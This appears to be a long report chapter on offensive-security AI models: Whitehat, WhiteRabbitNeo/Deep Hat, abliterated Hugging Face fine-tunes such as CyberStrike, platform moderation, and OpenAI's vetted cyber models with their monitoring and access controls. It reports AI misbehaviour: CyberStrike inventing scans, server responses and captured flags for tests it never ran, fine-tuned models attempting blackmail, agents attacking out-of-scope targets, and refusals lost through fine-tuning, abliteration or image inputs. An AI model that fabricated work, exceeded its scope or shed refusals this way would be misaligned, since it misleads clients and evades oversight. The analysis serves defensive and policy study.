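Quadux IT, a small German software company, claims to have fine-tuned a model to help with security requests while still refusing other harmful ones. The model, Whitehat, is a version of the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B for authorized security work and is published on Hugging Face. The company trained it on security requests paired with helpful answers, and on requests involving physical harm or child sexual abuse material paired with refusals. These refusal examples teach the model which refusals to keep, which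 ordinary attack training does not do, so under ordinary training those refusals may or may not survive.

The company's own test used 33 security requests, 10 plainly offensive requests and 18 harmful requests, none of which were in the training data. The reference version answered 32 of the security requests and all 10 offensive ones, and refused all 18 harmful ones. By Quadux's count, the original Qwen model answered 61% of the security requests and none of the offensive ones.

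These results support the claim that Whitehat treats the two kinds of request differently, but the test is small and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Even if the 18 harmful requests were a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 15%. Quadux published measurements for four compressed versions but did not test the full-precision weights, which it says behave identically. Quadux does not include fraud, harassment or invasion of privacy among the harms it says it trained the model to refuse.

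An earlier version of Quadux's model, trained only on text, complied when the company put requests for a pipe bomb and for methamphetamine inside images, though the original Qwen model had refused both. Quadux then added harmful images to the training, and the final model refused the requests. A model that refuses a typed request may therefore comply when the same request arrives in another form. An agent receives much of its input as web pages, files and command output, and Quadux reports no test of refusals in that setting and no test for deception.

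### The missing test on an offensive agent

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the experiment closest to an agent's working conditions. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on made-up records of multi-turn tool use. In test scenarios, the tuned models leaked information and attempted blackmail more often than the original. Training on harmless records alone still raised the rate to 15.5%, so the increase is hard to attribute to harmful content. Separate tests for scheming against the developer and for faking good behaviour found neither in any model. The harmful behaviour appeared only in particular situations, and none of the training taught the model to attack computers.

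A developer can reasonably expect security fine-tuning to weaken some unrelated refusals unless the training also protects them. An agent trained on openly requested attacks might also become hostile, particularly under prompts that resemble its training, but the experiments do not establish that it will. Most of the work on hostility used short conversations, and the closed models tested, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, are much less capable than those of 2026.

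To settle the question, researchers would need to train two copies of a current model, one with rewards for working exploits and the other with the same amount of agent training on ordinary software tasks. The second copy would let them separate the effect of learning to attack from the effect of agent training in general. They would run the original and both copies through long penetration tests with a realistic authorization brief, and count how often each model makes false statements in its reports, tries to disable monitoring, or helps with unrelated harmful requests planted in the tests. Tests of whether cyber models stay within scope cover a related risk, but without matched copies they cannot show whether attack training caused the behaviour.

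## Open-weight security language models released without refusal training

Developers have published open-weight models for offensive security since at least December 2023, when WhiteRabbitNeo appeared. Its creator, Migel Tissera, wrote on the product-launch site Product Hunt that it "does not have any safety alignment, intentionally". He wanted to serve honest penetration testers, who he said had been locked out of the large AI labs' models.

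Tissera built the first version, with 13 billion parameters, on Meta's Llama 2. In the model card (the documentation page published with a model), WhiteRabbitNeo describes the release as a public preview, meant partly "to assess the societal impact of such an AI". But a downloaded model doesn't send its maker usage records, so Tissera could learn little about its impact from the release.

### From WhiteRabbitNeo to Deep Hat

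WhiteRabbitNeo has changed its base model several times. A 33-billion-parameter version carries the licence of DeepSeek Coder, a Chinese coding model, and a later version carries the Llama 3.1 licence. According to Product Hunt, Kindo became the project's sponsor after its chief executive, Ron Williams, spoke with Tissera in spring 2024. Version 2.5 uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Kindo says the training set for that version grew from 100,000 samples of offensive and defensive security data to 1.7 million.

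Version 3 followed in May 2025. It has 7 billion parameters and is based on a Qwen coding model. Kindo's chief technology officer, Vann (2025), reports in *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3* that it was trained on over a million question-and-answer pairs. These range from simple recall to tasks such as finding the cause of a fault in a misconfigured file. This total and the earlier one may count different things, so the training set did not necessarily shrink.

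Despite all this data, Version 3 was not a strong agent. It solved 5% of Cybench, or two of its 40 contest tasks. In its launch announcement, Kindo (2025) reported 22.5% for the best general model of the time and argued that such models need 60 to 100 times the computing resources. Later that year, Kong and colleagues' reward-trained model scored three times as high as Version 3.

In July 2025 Kindo (2025) renamed the line Deep Hat and announced a 32-billion-parameter version for its commercial platform. The public can still download Kindo's smaller *DeepHat V1 7B* and the original 13-billion-parameter model, whose page showed 461 downloads in a month in the summer of 2026. Kindo keeps the original project online "for reference". Version 2, which has 30 billion parameters, is proprietary and runs inside Kindo's platform. Kindo claims on its product page, *Deep Hat v2*, that the model "decisively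 outperforms" models up to four times its size on contest tasks, but gives no scores.

Kindo sells its newest model and keeps the older ones publicly available. The public models will fall further behind, but other developers can apply the same approach to a newer base model. By the time Kindo presented WhiteRabbitNeo on Product Hunt, people had downloaded the project's datasets more than 5,000 times.

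### The small fine-tunes of 2026

By 2026, one person could make a model of this kind. Makers usually start with a recent Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters. They fine-tune it on examples of attack work, compress it to fit on one or two graphics cards, and upload it to Hugging Face with a notice that it is for authorized testing only. The marketing can conflict with the notice. For example, *Qwen3.6 27B Nemesis GGUF* on Hugging Face advertises an uncensored "inescapable adversary" intended for authorized work.

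Fine-tuning is cheap because the maker does not have to retrain the whole model. A common method called low-rank adaptation leaves each original table of weights W unchanged, learns two much thinner tables A and B, and adds their product, up to a scaling factor:

new weights = W + B × A

For the current version of CyberStrike-OffSec-35B, the developer Orhan Yildirim trained only 42.3 million parameters, about 0.12% of the model's 35 billion, on 300 examples.

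Makers of such models sometimes acknowledge that their training adds little attack knowledge. According to the description of another Qwen fine-tune on AlphaNeural, the training teaches "how an agent should talk and decide, not new security facts". Yildirim likewise writes that the concepts of offensive security are already present in the untuned Qwen model. If they are right, the skill of these models depends mostly on the base models that companies such as Alibaba release, and it will rise with each new one even if hobbyists' methods stay the same.

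Attack training may leave some of the base model's refusals in place. In August 2026, another uploader published Featherless' *Huihui-CyberStrike-OffSec-35B-abliterated* (2026), a copy of CyberStrike with its refusals removed. This suggests CyberStrike still refused some requests after attack training, though neither maker reports how many.

Users without suitable hardware can rent a refusal-free model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered open-weight models through a web browser and had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Such a company could still monitor requests and cut off customers, which nobody can do to someone running a downloaded copy.

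### CyberStrike's scores and its missing tool calls

The first model card for CyberStrike, *CyberStrike-OffSec-35B* on Hugging Face, promoted the model as the "#1 Ranked Open-Source Model" for cybersecurity, based on a set of knowledge tests. On one of them, SecEval, CyberStrike answered 81.39% of 2,189 questions correctly, ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 79.07%. The ranking listed only four models, and the other two were GPT-3.5-turbo and the small Yi-6B.

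The card also ranked CyberStrike too high on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of 9,189 questions. It listed CyberStrike fourth with 86.61%, above two models with 87.00%, although the card's own figures put CyberStrike sixth.

More seriously, the card included no score for the untuned Qwen model, so a reader cannot tell whether the training improved CyberStrike's knowledge. The card compared CyberStrike with models from 2023 and 2024, which a 2026 base model might have beaten without any security training.

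Yildirim trained this version in two stages. The first used attack scenarios, including evading software that detects intruders. The second used 115,250 pairs of answers, each containing an expert's answer and a superficial one, to make the model more likely to give the expert's. Some of the pairs were meant to teach the correct use of security tools.

Users then complained of "broken tool calling", "simulated executions" and "faked engagements". Yildirim withdrew the model, trained a replacement and published a comparison of both versions with untuned Qwen. The comparison used 24 scenarios, most with target names or wording that the model had not seen in training. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, reproduces the replacement's model card.

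| Result in 24 scenarios | Untuned Qwen3.6 | First CyberStrike | Re-released CyberStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a genuine tool call | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| Chose the correct tool or helper agent | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Stopped cleanly | 21 | 3 | 24 |

A tool call is text in an exact format that the harness recognizes and turns into a command. The first CyberStrike wrote its intended actions as ordinary prose, so the harness ran nothing. The model then described entire penetration tests that had never taken place, with made-up network scans, server responses and captured flags. Yildirim traced the fault to training examples that showed tool calls in the wrong format.

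The first CyberStrike could answer many questions about attacks but could not carry out any of the actions in its harness. The knowledge tests could not have detected this failure, because a model can pick the right answer to a question about scanning without being able to start a scan. An agent also has to wait for the real output, base its next step on it and recognize when the work is finished.

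The tests also did not show that fine-tuning had removed the model's ability to make genuine tool calls, because its knowledge scores stayed high. Untuned Qwen made genuine calls in 22 of the 24 scenarios. A buyer who compared CyberStrike with GPT-4-turbo on SecEval would have chosen CyberStrike, a worse agent than the free model it was built from.

This evidence comes from one model, which its maker tested on a small set of scenarios. A more forgiving harness might have turned some of the model's prose into commands, but the invented results would still have been a problem. The case shows only that a model can score high on question-and-answer tests and still have no working agent skill, so neither a maker selling a model nor a critic warning about it can use such scores as evidence that it can carry out attacks.

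The replacement is better than the first version, but its advantage over untuned Qwen is narrow. It made fewer genuine tool calls than Qwen but chose the correct tool or helper more often, partly because it had learned the names that Yildirim's harness uses for its helper agents, which Qwen got wrong. On this point, the new card reads "we did not make the model smarter". None of the three measures in the table shows whether an attack would succeed.

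For a penetration tester, invented results are worse than a refusal, because a refusal is obvious but a made-up scan that finds nothing could convince a customer that an untested system is safe. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told SecurityWeek that users should check everything WhiteRabbitNeo produces. To prevent false statements, Kindo relies on retrieval, in which the model looks up current vulnerability records before answering. That can correct a wrong fact about a known flaw, but it would not stop a model from inventing the output of a scan it never ran.

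### What the model cards leave out

The model card for DeepHat V1 reports no test results. CyberStrike's first card lists more than a dozen scores, but the nearest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The check for invented results in the re-release is more useful because it tests whether the model is honest while working. Featherless' *CyberStrike-OffSec-35B* (2026) reports no invented results for the new version and widespread ones for the old.

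These model cards do not report how often the model refuses harmful requests, inside or outside security, before and after training. Quadux's Whitehat is an exception, with a small test of both kinds of request. Without these figures, buyers cannot verify that a model is uncensored, and the public cannot tell whether attack training also removed refusals on other topics, such as weapons. Uploaders of refusal-free models who publish a refusal rate can use a low figure to advertise the model.

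The cards also omit tests of whether the model stays within a scope. Hugging Face's *Sentinel-R2.1 GGUF* page describes a downloadable testing agent that receives a target scope and a tool for running commands, then gains as much access as it can. A customer would want to know how often such an agent interacts with a machine outside the scope when that machine offers an easier route.

Resistance to prompt injection matters more for these models than for an ordinary assistant, because an attack agent reads so much text from systems that somebody else controls. An intruder already inside the customer's network could leave instructions there for the agent to find. Security fine-tuning lowered this resistance in ElZemity and colleagues' experiments. Kindo's model card and the two CyberStrike model cards don't include a prompt injection test.

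### What a licence can enforce after a download

Each model in the WhiteRabbitNeo line combines its base model's licence with the project's own list of banned uses, which is the same for the first model and DeepHat V1. The list prohibits illegal use, all military use, harm to minors and discrimination, among other things. It doesn't mention hacking, so only the ban on illegal use covers an attack without the owner's permission. CyberStrike's original disclaimer explicitly requires written authorization before any test.

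A licence of this kind has no technical effect, because the model runs the same way whether or not the user obeys it. To enforce it, the maker would have to discover a breach, identify the user and go to court. If the model runs on a private computer, the maker has no logs or customer account to start from. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit a crime by hacking a company.

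Licences have more influence on companies, which have lawyers and assets to protect. A defence contractor might avoid DeepHat V1 because of its military clause, which prohibits something the law allows. But even honest users can miss the clause, because the licence label on the model card lists only Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits any use, including military use. The extra restrictions appear further down the page.

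DeepHat V1's terms protect its creators more than the public. Users accept sole responsibility for what they do with the model and promise to cover any claims against its creators. The creators could collect only what a user can pay, and they would first have to find the user. The promise also binds only people who accepted the terms, so it doesn't bind a hospital that an intruder attacks with the model.

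Makers have little control over an open-weight model after releasing it, even if they want to withdraw it. Yildirim removed CyberStrike's faulty weights and put a warning on the compressed version, but another user's copy on Hugging Face, *CyberStrike OffSec 35B*, still displayed the old card with the "#1" claim and all the original scores. Yildirim also changed the licence from Apache 2.0 to one that Featherless lists only as "other", but Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so people who obtained the first version under it may keep using and sharing it.

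Copying also spreads models that their makers have not withdrawn. *DeepHat-V1-7B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face, is a conversion that an unrelated user made for home computers, and its page showed 307 downloads in a month. The user kept Kindo's restrictions on the page, but the model would have worked just as well without them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 policy paper, examines why the usual safeguards often stop working once weights are public.

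### Why defenders want a local copy

Defenders want open-weight models partly for the same permanence that makes licences ineffective. A provider can change its filters, close an account or withdraw a model, as the export restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed, but nobody can take back a model that a security team has downloaded. Williams made this argument in Kindo's announcement: "If your AI automation depends on a third-party API, it's not yours."

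Kindo's newest product, Deep Hat version 2, only partly meets that standard. Customers can run it on their own premises, which keeps their data private. But it is proprietary, so they depend on Kindo instead of a large laboratory.

Privacy matters to penetration testers as well as to exploit companies such as Crowdfense. A test produces a list of a company's weaknesses, often with working passwords, and sending it to an outside provider creates another copy that someone could steal. Vann also recommends version 3 of WhiteRabbitNeo for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection and so cannot use a hosted model.

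Local models are also cheap to run. Version 3 runs on a single data-centre graphics card or some high-end laptops. The saving is worth less if the model rarely succeeds, and version 3 succeeded at only two of 40 tasks. Small models trained for a narrow job, like the one from Normann and colleagues, offer better value.

These are reasons to run a model locally, and they apply equally to an open-weight model that still refuses some requests. For instance, Hugging Face needed only a general model, GLM-5.2, for its log analysis in July 2026.

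Removing refusals matters more when a tester wants the model to write an attack. The unaltered Qwen model would not do this in Quadux's test, though a professional brief might have changed some of its answers. The case for a refusal-free model is therefore strongest for teams that write exploits and cannot use a hosted service, and much weaker for reading logs or repairing settings.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

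Most of these models reach users through Hugging Face, so its moderators could limit access even though licences cannot. Estimates of how many refusal-free models it hosts vary with the definition. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published in Transformer, reports more than 6,500 in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool that removes refusals). CBS News counted more than 29,000 using a broader definition.

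Most of the tags show only that somebody removed a general model's refusals, and one model can appear many times in different compressed formats, so none of these numbers is a count of attack models. The growth since 2024 shows that removing refusals has become easy and popular, but the numbers don't measure how many of the resulting models could break into a computer.

Hugging Face's content policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or close the uploader's account. Another clause lets it moderate other kinds of material as the technology develops, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria or procedure for doing so.

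The policy is hard to apply to security models because it depends on what a model was designed for. A penetration-testing model is designed to gain access to systems, but whether that access is authorized depends on the user. The rule on malicious code, read literally, could cover any model that writes exploits on request, including WhiteRabbitNeo, which has stayed on the platform for years. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model produces child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, but this duty does not cover attack code.

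In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that the uploader claims refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for offensive attacks and left others.

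The removal seems to be partly a reaction to the name, since a similar model with a less explicit name survived. The name cannot be the whole explanation, because Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers describe it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. A new rule doesn't explain the timing either, since ConductAtlas recorded no change to the policy between August and late October. Most likely, Hugging Face acts on individual cases that come to its attention, without a consistent standard. If it did enforce the policy by name, uploaders could avoid removal by choosing less explicit names.

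Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the results to everyone. Tools that automate the removal have narrowed this difference, though a ready-made copy still saves less skilled users the work. Woodward also acknowledges that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Transformer article.

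Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the Heretic tool, replies that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Neither article gives data to support this, and download counts do not show why people download a model. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

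Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for ways to customize models without removing nearly all their safeguards. Whitehat is one attempt at this, though its users could still remove the remaining refusals.

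## Laboratory cyber models for vetted users

Large laboratories run their strongest models on their own machines, so they can choose who uses them and close misused accounts, which the makers of open-weight models cannot do. OpenAI has used this control to offer users it has vetted models that seldom refuse to write an attack. It released four in 2026, first through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and later through Daybreak, its brand for security products.

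### OpenAI's four cyber models

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April in response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, it refused fewer legitimate security requests than general models and could help analyse compiled programs, which is useful when a tester has no source code. gu-log's *GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026) explains that only users at the highest of several verification levels could use it. Individuals applied online, and companies through their OpenAI representative.

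GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI says in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

The announcement compares three levels of access, using a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to aim it at a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack, but reported testing it only on a local service. The request named a target and gave no evidence that the user owned it, so the only sign of permission was OpenAI's approval of the account.

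OpenAI said in May that its safeguards blocked credential theft, hiding from defenders, keeping long-term access to a system, deploying malware and attacking third parties, even for approved users. A system's owner can legitimately ask a penetration tester to do several of these things. Researchers who used GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI set out to reduce them in the next model.

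That model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model at the time, and trained it to be more skilled at security work as well as more willing to do it. The added skills included finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) and chaining several exploits together.

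On the same day, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as Sol without the filters that screen the public's security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red gives the specially trained cyber models to people whose authorized work includes developing exploits or attacking systems to test them.

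OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Red customers and said the rest would get it within weeks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that was trained for authorized vulnerability research. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 flaws as high severity. Apart from Mozilla's rating, the evidence for these results comes mainly from OpenAI.

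GPT-6 Cyber still has limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes a test by Dragos, an industrial security company. In a mock power plant, the model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective equipment. OpenAI says it refined the safeguards after that test.

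### What the completion rate isolates

With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI published a measure called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It is the share of internal test requests that a model answers rather than refuses. The requests cover exploit chains, bypassing login checks, privilege escalation and other advanced attack work.

| System | Training | Access | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
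| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | Public, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | Daybreak Blue, without those filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Sol has the same weights with and without the filters, so the difference of half a percentage point comes from the filters alone. Replacing unfiltered Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber adds another 93 points, so nearly all the change comes from training. When a Blue user sends these requests, the filter no longer blocks them, but the model itself still refuses.

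Filters could still make a large difference when the model does not refuse. A user gets help only if the model answers and the filter lets the exchange through, and Sol refused so often that the filters had almost nothing to block. OpenAI did not publish a completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public filters, which would show how much they block when the model answers.

Filters also obstruct work that Sol would otherwise do, such as the log analysis Hugging Face needed in July. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue closes the gap Hugging Face's team ran into.

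Blue also allows serious vulnerability research. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, pointed Sol at code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others at least as serious. Within two hours, it found a flaw that could let an intruder take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. A completion rate of 2.0% therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of useful, and potentially dangerous, help.

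Sol's rates are low partly because OpenAI's requests were for advanced attack work, whereas Campbell and colleagues studied the students' defensive requests. One request OpenAI published was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and reads a browser's cookies, with no mention of permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused.

A professional brief might have changed some of Sol's answers, as it did for the general models in the 400-run experiment. But a newer result suggests OpenAI's general models have become harder to persuade. Even with Blue access, Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote software, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

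The 95% score on RemoteExploitBench measures whether a model's exploits work, while the 95% completion rate measures willingness, and a model can willingly write an exploit that fails. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but according to OpenAI's announcement, Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's August announcement does not report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses plainly criminal requests from vetted users, a figure that would make the completion rate more informative. It also does not report whether the model still refuses harmful requests outside security, a behavior that cyber training can weaken. OpenAI said a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests, would follow.

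Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of requests for authorized red teaming, or simulating an attacker. Because OpenAI split these requests into categories, the figures do not show whether the new model refuses fewer requests than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Conditions in place of refusals

A model that answers nearly every attack request needs safeguards outside its weights. OpenAI's August announcement lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations.

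Justicz said he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. An identity check like this shows OpenAI who the user is, but not whether they have permission to attack any system. In a legal attestation, the user vouches that they have permission. Attestations give OpenAI grounds to close an account and may help a prosecutor later, but a dishonest user can easily sign one.

Account security makes it harder for someone else to use an approved user's account. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, small devices needed in addition to a password. In May it had let organizations attest instead that their own sign-in systems resist phishing. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API (the connection other software uses to reach a model) must also come from approved networks.

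Monitoring is needed to catch what initial vetting misses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites officials as saying that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorization. These checks could address the central weakness of identity vetting, but they depend on OpenAI having an accurate record of what the owner authorized.

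In August OpenAI left much of the containment to customers. It advised them to specify the authorized systems and actions, enforce those limits with permission settings, and keep security work away from production systems and the open internet. It also "strongly" encouraged users of Codex, its coding agent, to turn on automatic review, which examines actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. OpenAI did not require it, and organizations can rewrite the review policy. The same model can therefore be well contained or have broad access, depending on the customer.

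OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and reports that the model attacks out-of-scope services far less often than its predecessor. This restraint is trained into the weights, but it differs from a refusal because the model still attacks targets the user has authorized.

### What the High and Critical ratings track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for frontier safety rates models by what they can do. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company's December 2025 description of High cyber capability. A model at this level can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

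The Critical threshold covers a wider and more independent ability. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, it includes working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" and new attack strategies that a model can devise and carry out from start to finish against hardened targets. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that no person has to direct each step.

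OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the same as Sol. In OpenAI's tests, the cyber version improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach Critical. The share of advanced attack requests that the model answered rose from 2% to 95%, but this didn't change the rating because the rating depends on skill. A rating based on skill is reasonable for deciding how well to guard a model's weights, but the share of attack requests it answers is at least as relevant to deciding who should be allowed to use it.

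The rating rose to Critical when the base model changed. Astra had already received that rating in September, before OpenAI released a cyber version of it. OpenAI sells Astra broadly but restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted Red customers, so a Critical rating does not by itself lead to vetted access. OpenAI seems to accept broad release for Astra because the public version refuses advanced attack requests and has safeguards around it.

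OpenAI planned to safeguard High models with access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing network traffic, monitoring, and training to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The cyber versions replace much of the refusal training with user vetting.

For Astra, OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring and began encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Encryption is especially important for GPT-6 Cyber, because a thief who obtained its weights could run it without an identity check, an approved network or a monitor. The stolen model would be as hard to recall as any model on Hugging Face, and much more capable of attacks than the small fine-tunes there.

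### Anthropic's and Google's programmes

Anthropic and Google also reserve their most cyber-capable systems for vetted users. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names Anthropic's Glasswing programme and Google's access scheme for Flash Cyber as the counterparts of Daybreak. It concludes that the laboratories deliberately keep off-the-shelf products a step behind what they know their models can do.

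Besides its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic runs Glasswing, which gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes differed most in size at the start. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group of major companies, while OpenAI aimed GPT-5.4-Cyber at a broader set of verified defenders.

A laboratory with a few dozen large customers can know each of them and what they are testing. OpenAI's Daybreak has thousands of participants, so OpenAI must rely more on documents and automated monitoring. But the programme also reaches people a smaller one would exclude. Governments can narrow access further, as the United States did with Mythos 5.

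Google offers Flash Cyber only to vetted defenders. OpenAI's completion rate does not cover Anthropic's or Google's models, so it cannot show which company's vetted users face the fewest refusals.

### Small defenders

Vetting may exclude the people with the least protection. A large bank can assign staff to apply for access and prove that it runs its own security tests, while a freelance tester or a three-person software company may struggle to do the same. Criminals, meanwhile, can use open-weight models with their refusals removed.

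OpenAI replies that it wants to extend Daybreak to organizations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. On its *Daybreak* product page, it promises $1 billion in subsidized access over six months. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register interest. The money is substantial for those groups, since Justicz alone spent about $5,000 finding several exploits. But the list leaves out freelance testers and small commercial software companies like the one whose engineer complained about Anthropic's checks.

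Small companies can also benefit from OpenAI's cyber models without passing its vetting themselves, by hiring one of its partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may build the models into their products and use them in work for customers.

Volunteer maintainers may be limited more by a shortage of labour than by access to models, because a model can find flaws faster than they can check and repair them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with the security company Trail of Bits, adds expert reviewers for this reason. It lists 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects and 458 repairs that maintainers have accepted. The gap gives an idea of how much work follows a discovery, though some findings may be wrong or duplicated.

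Individuals who already have access are losing part of it. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that from 20 November, personal accounts can no longer use Daybreak Blue through the API, so their requests there will get the ordinary refusals again. They can still use Blue in Codex, but a tester who built a separate harness around the API needs a business account. Justicz believes that OpenAI recently made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, but this is one user's impression.

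### Confidential data

Some testers already used local models to avoid exposing a client's code or unpatched flaws, and OpenAI gave them more reason for concern in October.

According to Infobae, OpenAI told members that from 29 November it would train models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had opted out of training. Until then, the account security setting that individuals had to enable had also switched training off. Business customers and sessions under zero-retention terms were exempt. OpenAI said the data would help it strengthen safeguards against misuse, but did not say whether it would filter out unpatched flaws.

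Users objected at once, and OpenAI promised a separate opt-out. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that by 5 November OpenAI was telling customers they could continue to keep their Daybreak usage out of training. If the opt-out works as promised, it answers the main complaint, but it does not make the sessions private from OpenAI, because a company can monitor conversations for misuse without training on them. Testers whose contracts forbid sending client data to an outside company still need a local model or special terms.

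### Stolen and lent accounts

An intruder who steals a Red account could get a model that answers 95% of advanced attack requests, whereas the model available through an ordinary OpenAI account refuses most of them. Hardware keys make the theft much harder because a stolen password is no longer enough. The approved-network rule adds a second barrier for GPT-6 Cyber, although an intruder already inside the customer's network may get past it.

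Neither measure prevents an approved user from lending an account or misusing it. The user has the key, connects from the right network and can describe a victim's server as an authorized target. Monitoring may detect a sudden change in the kind of work or a target unconnected with the customer, but a penetration tester's targets change with every contract. Authorization is even harder to check for partners, because OpenAI has vetted the partner but the permission comes from the partner's customer.

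Misuse is easier to trace under vetted access than with a downloaded model, because OpenAI has the user's name, a signed attestation and, in most cases, a record of the session. An approved user who attacks a stranger is therefore more likely to be caught, and OpenAI can also end their access. This probably deters professionals with careers to lose more than it deters somebody using a false identity.

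Closing an account cannot recover the output the user has already saved. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distill its models, which means training another model on their answers. A vetted account would be valuable for this because a cyber model's answers contain the attack work that public models withhold. OpenAI's May and August announcements give no figures for stolen, lent or misused accounts, so outsiders cannot estimate how often vetting fails.

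## How a commercial testing agent works within agreed limits

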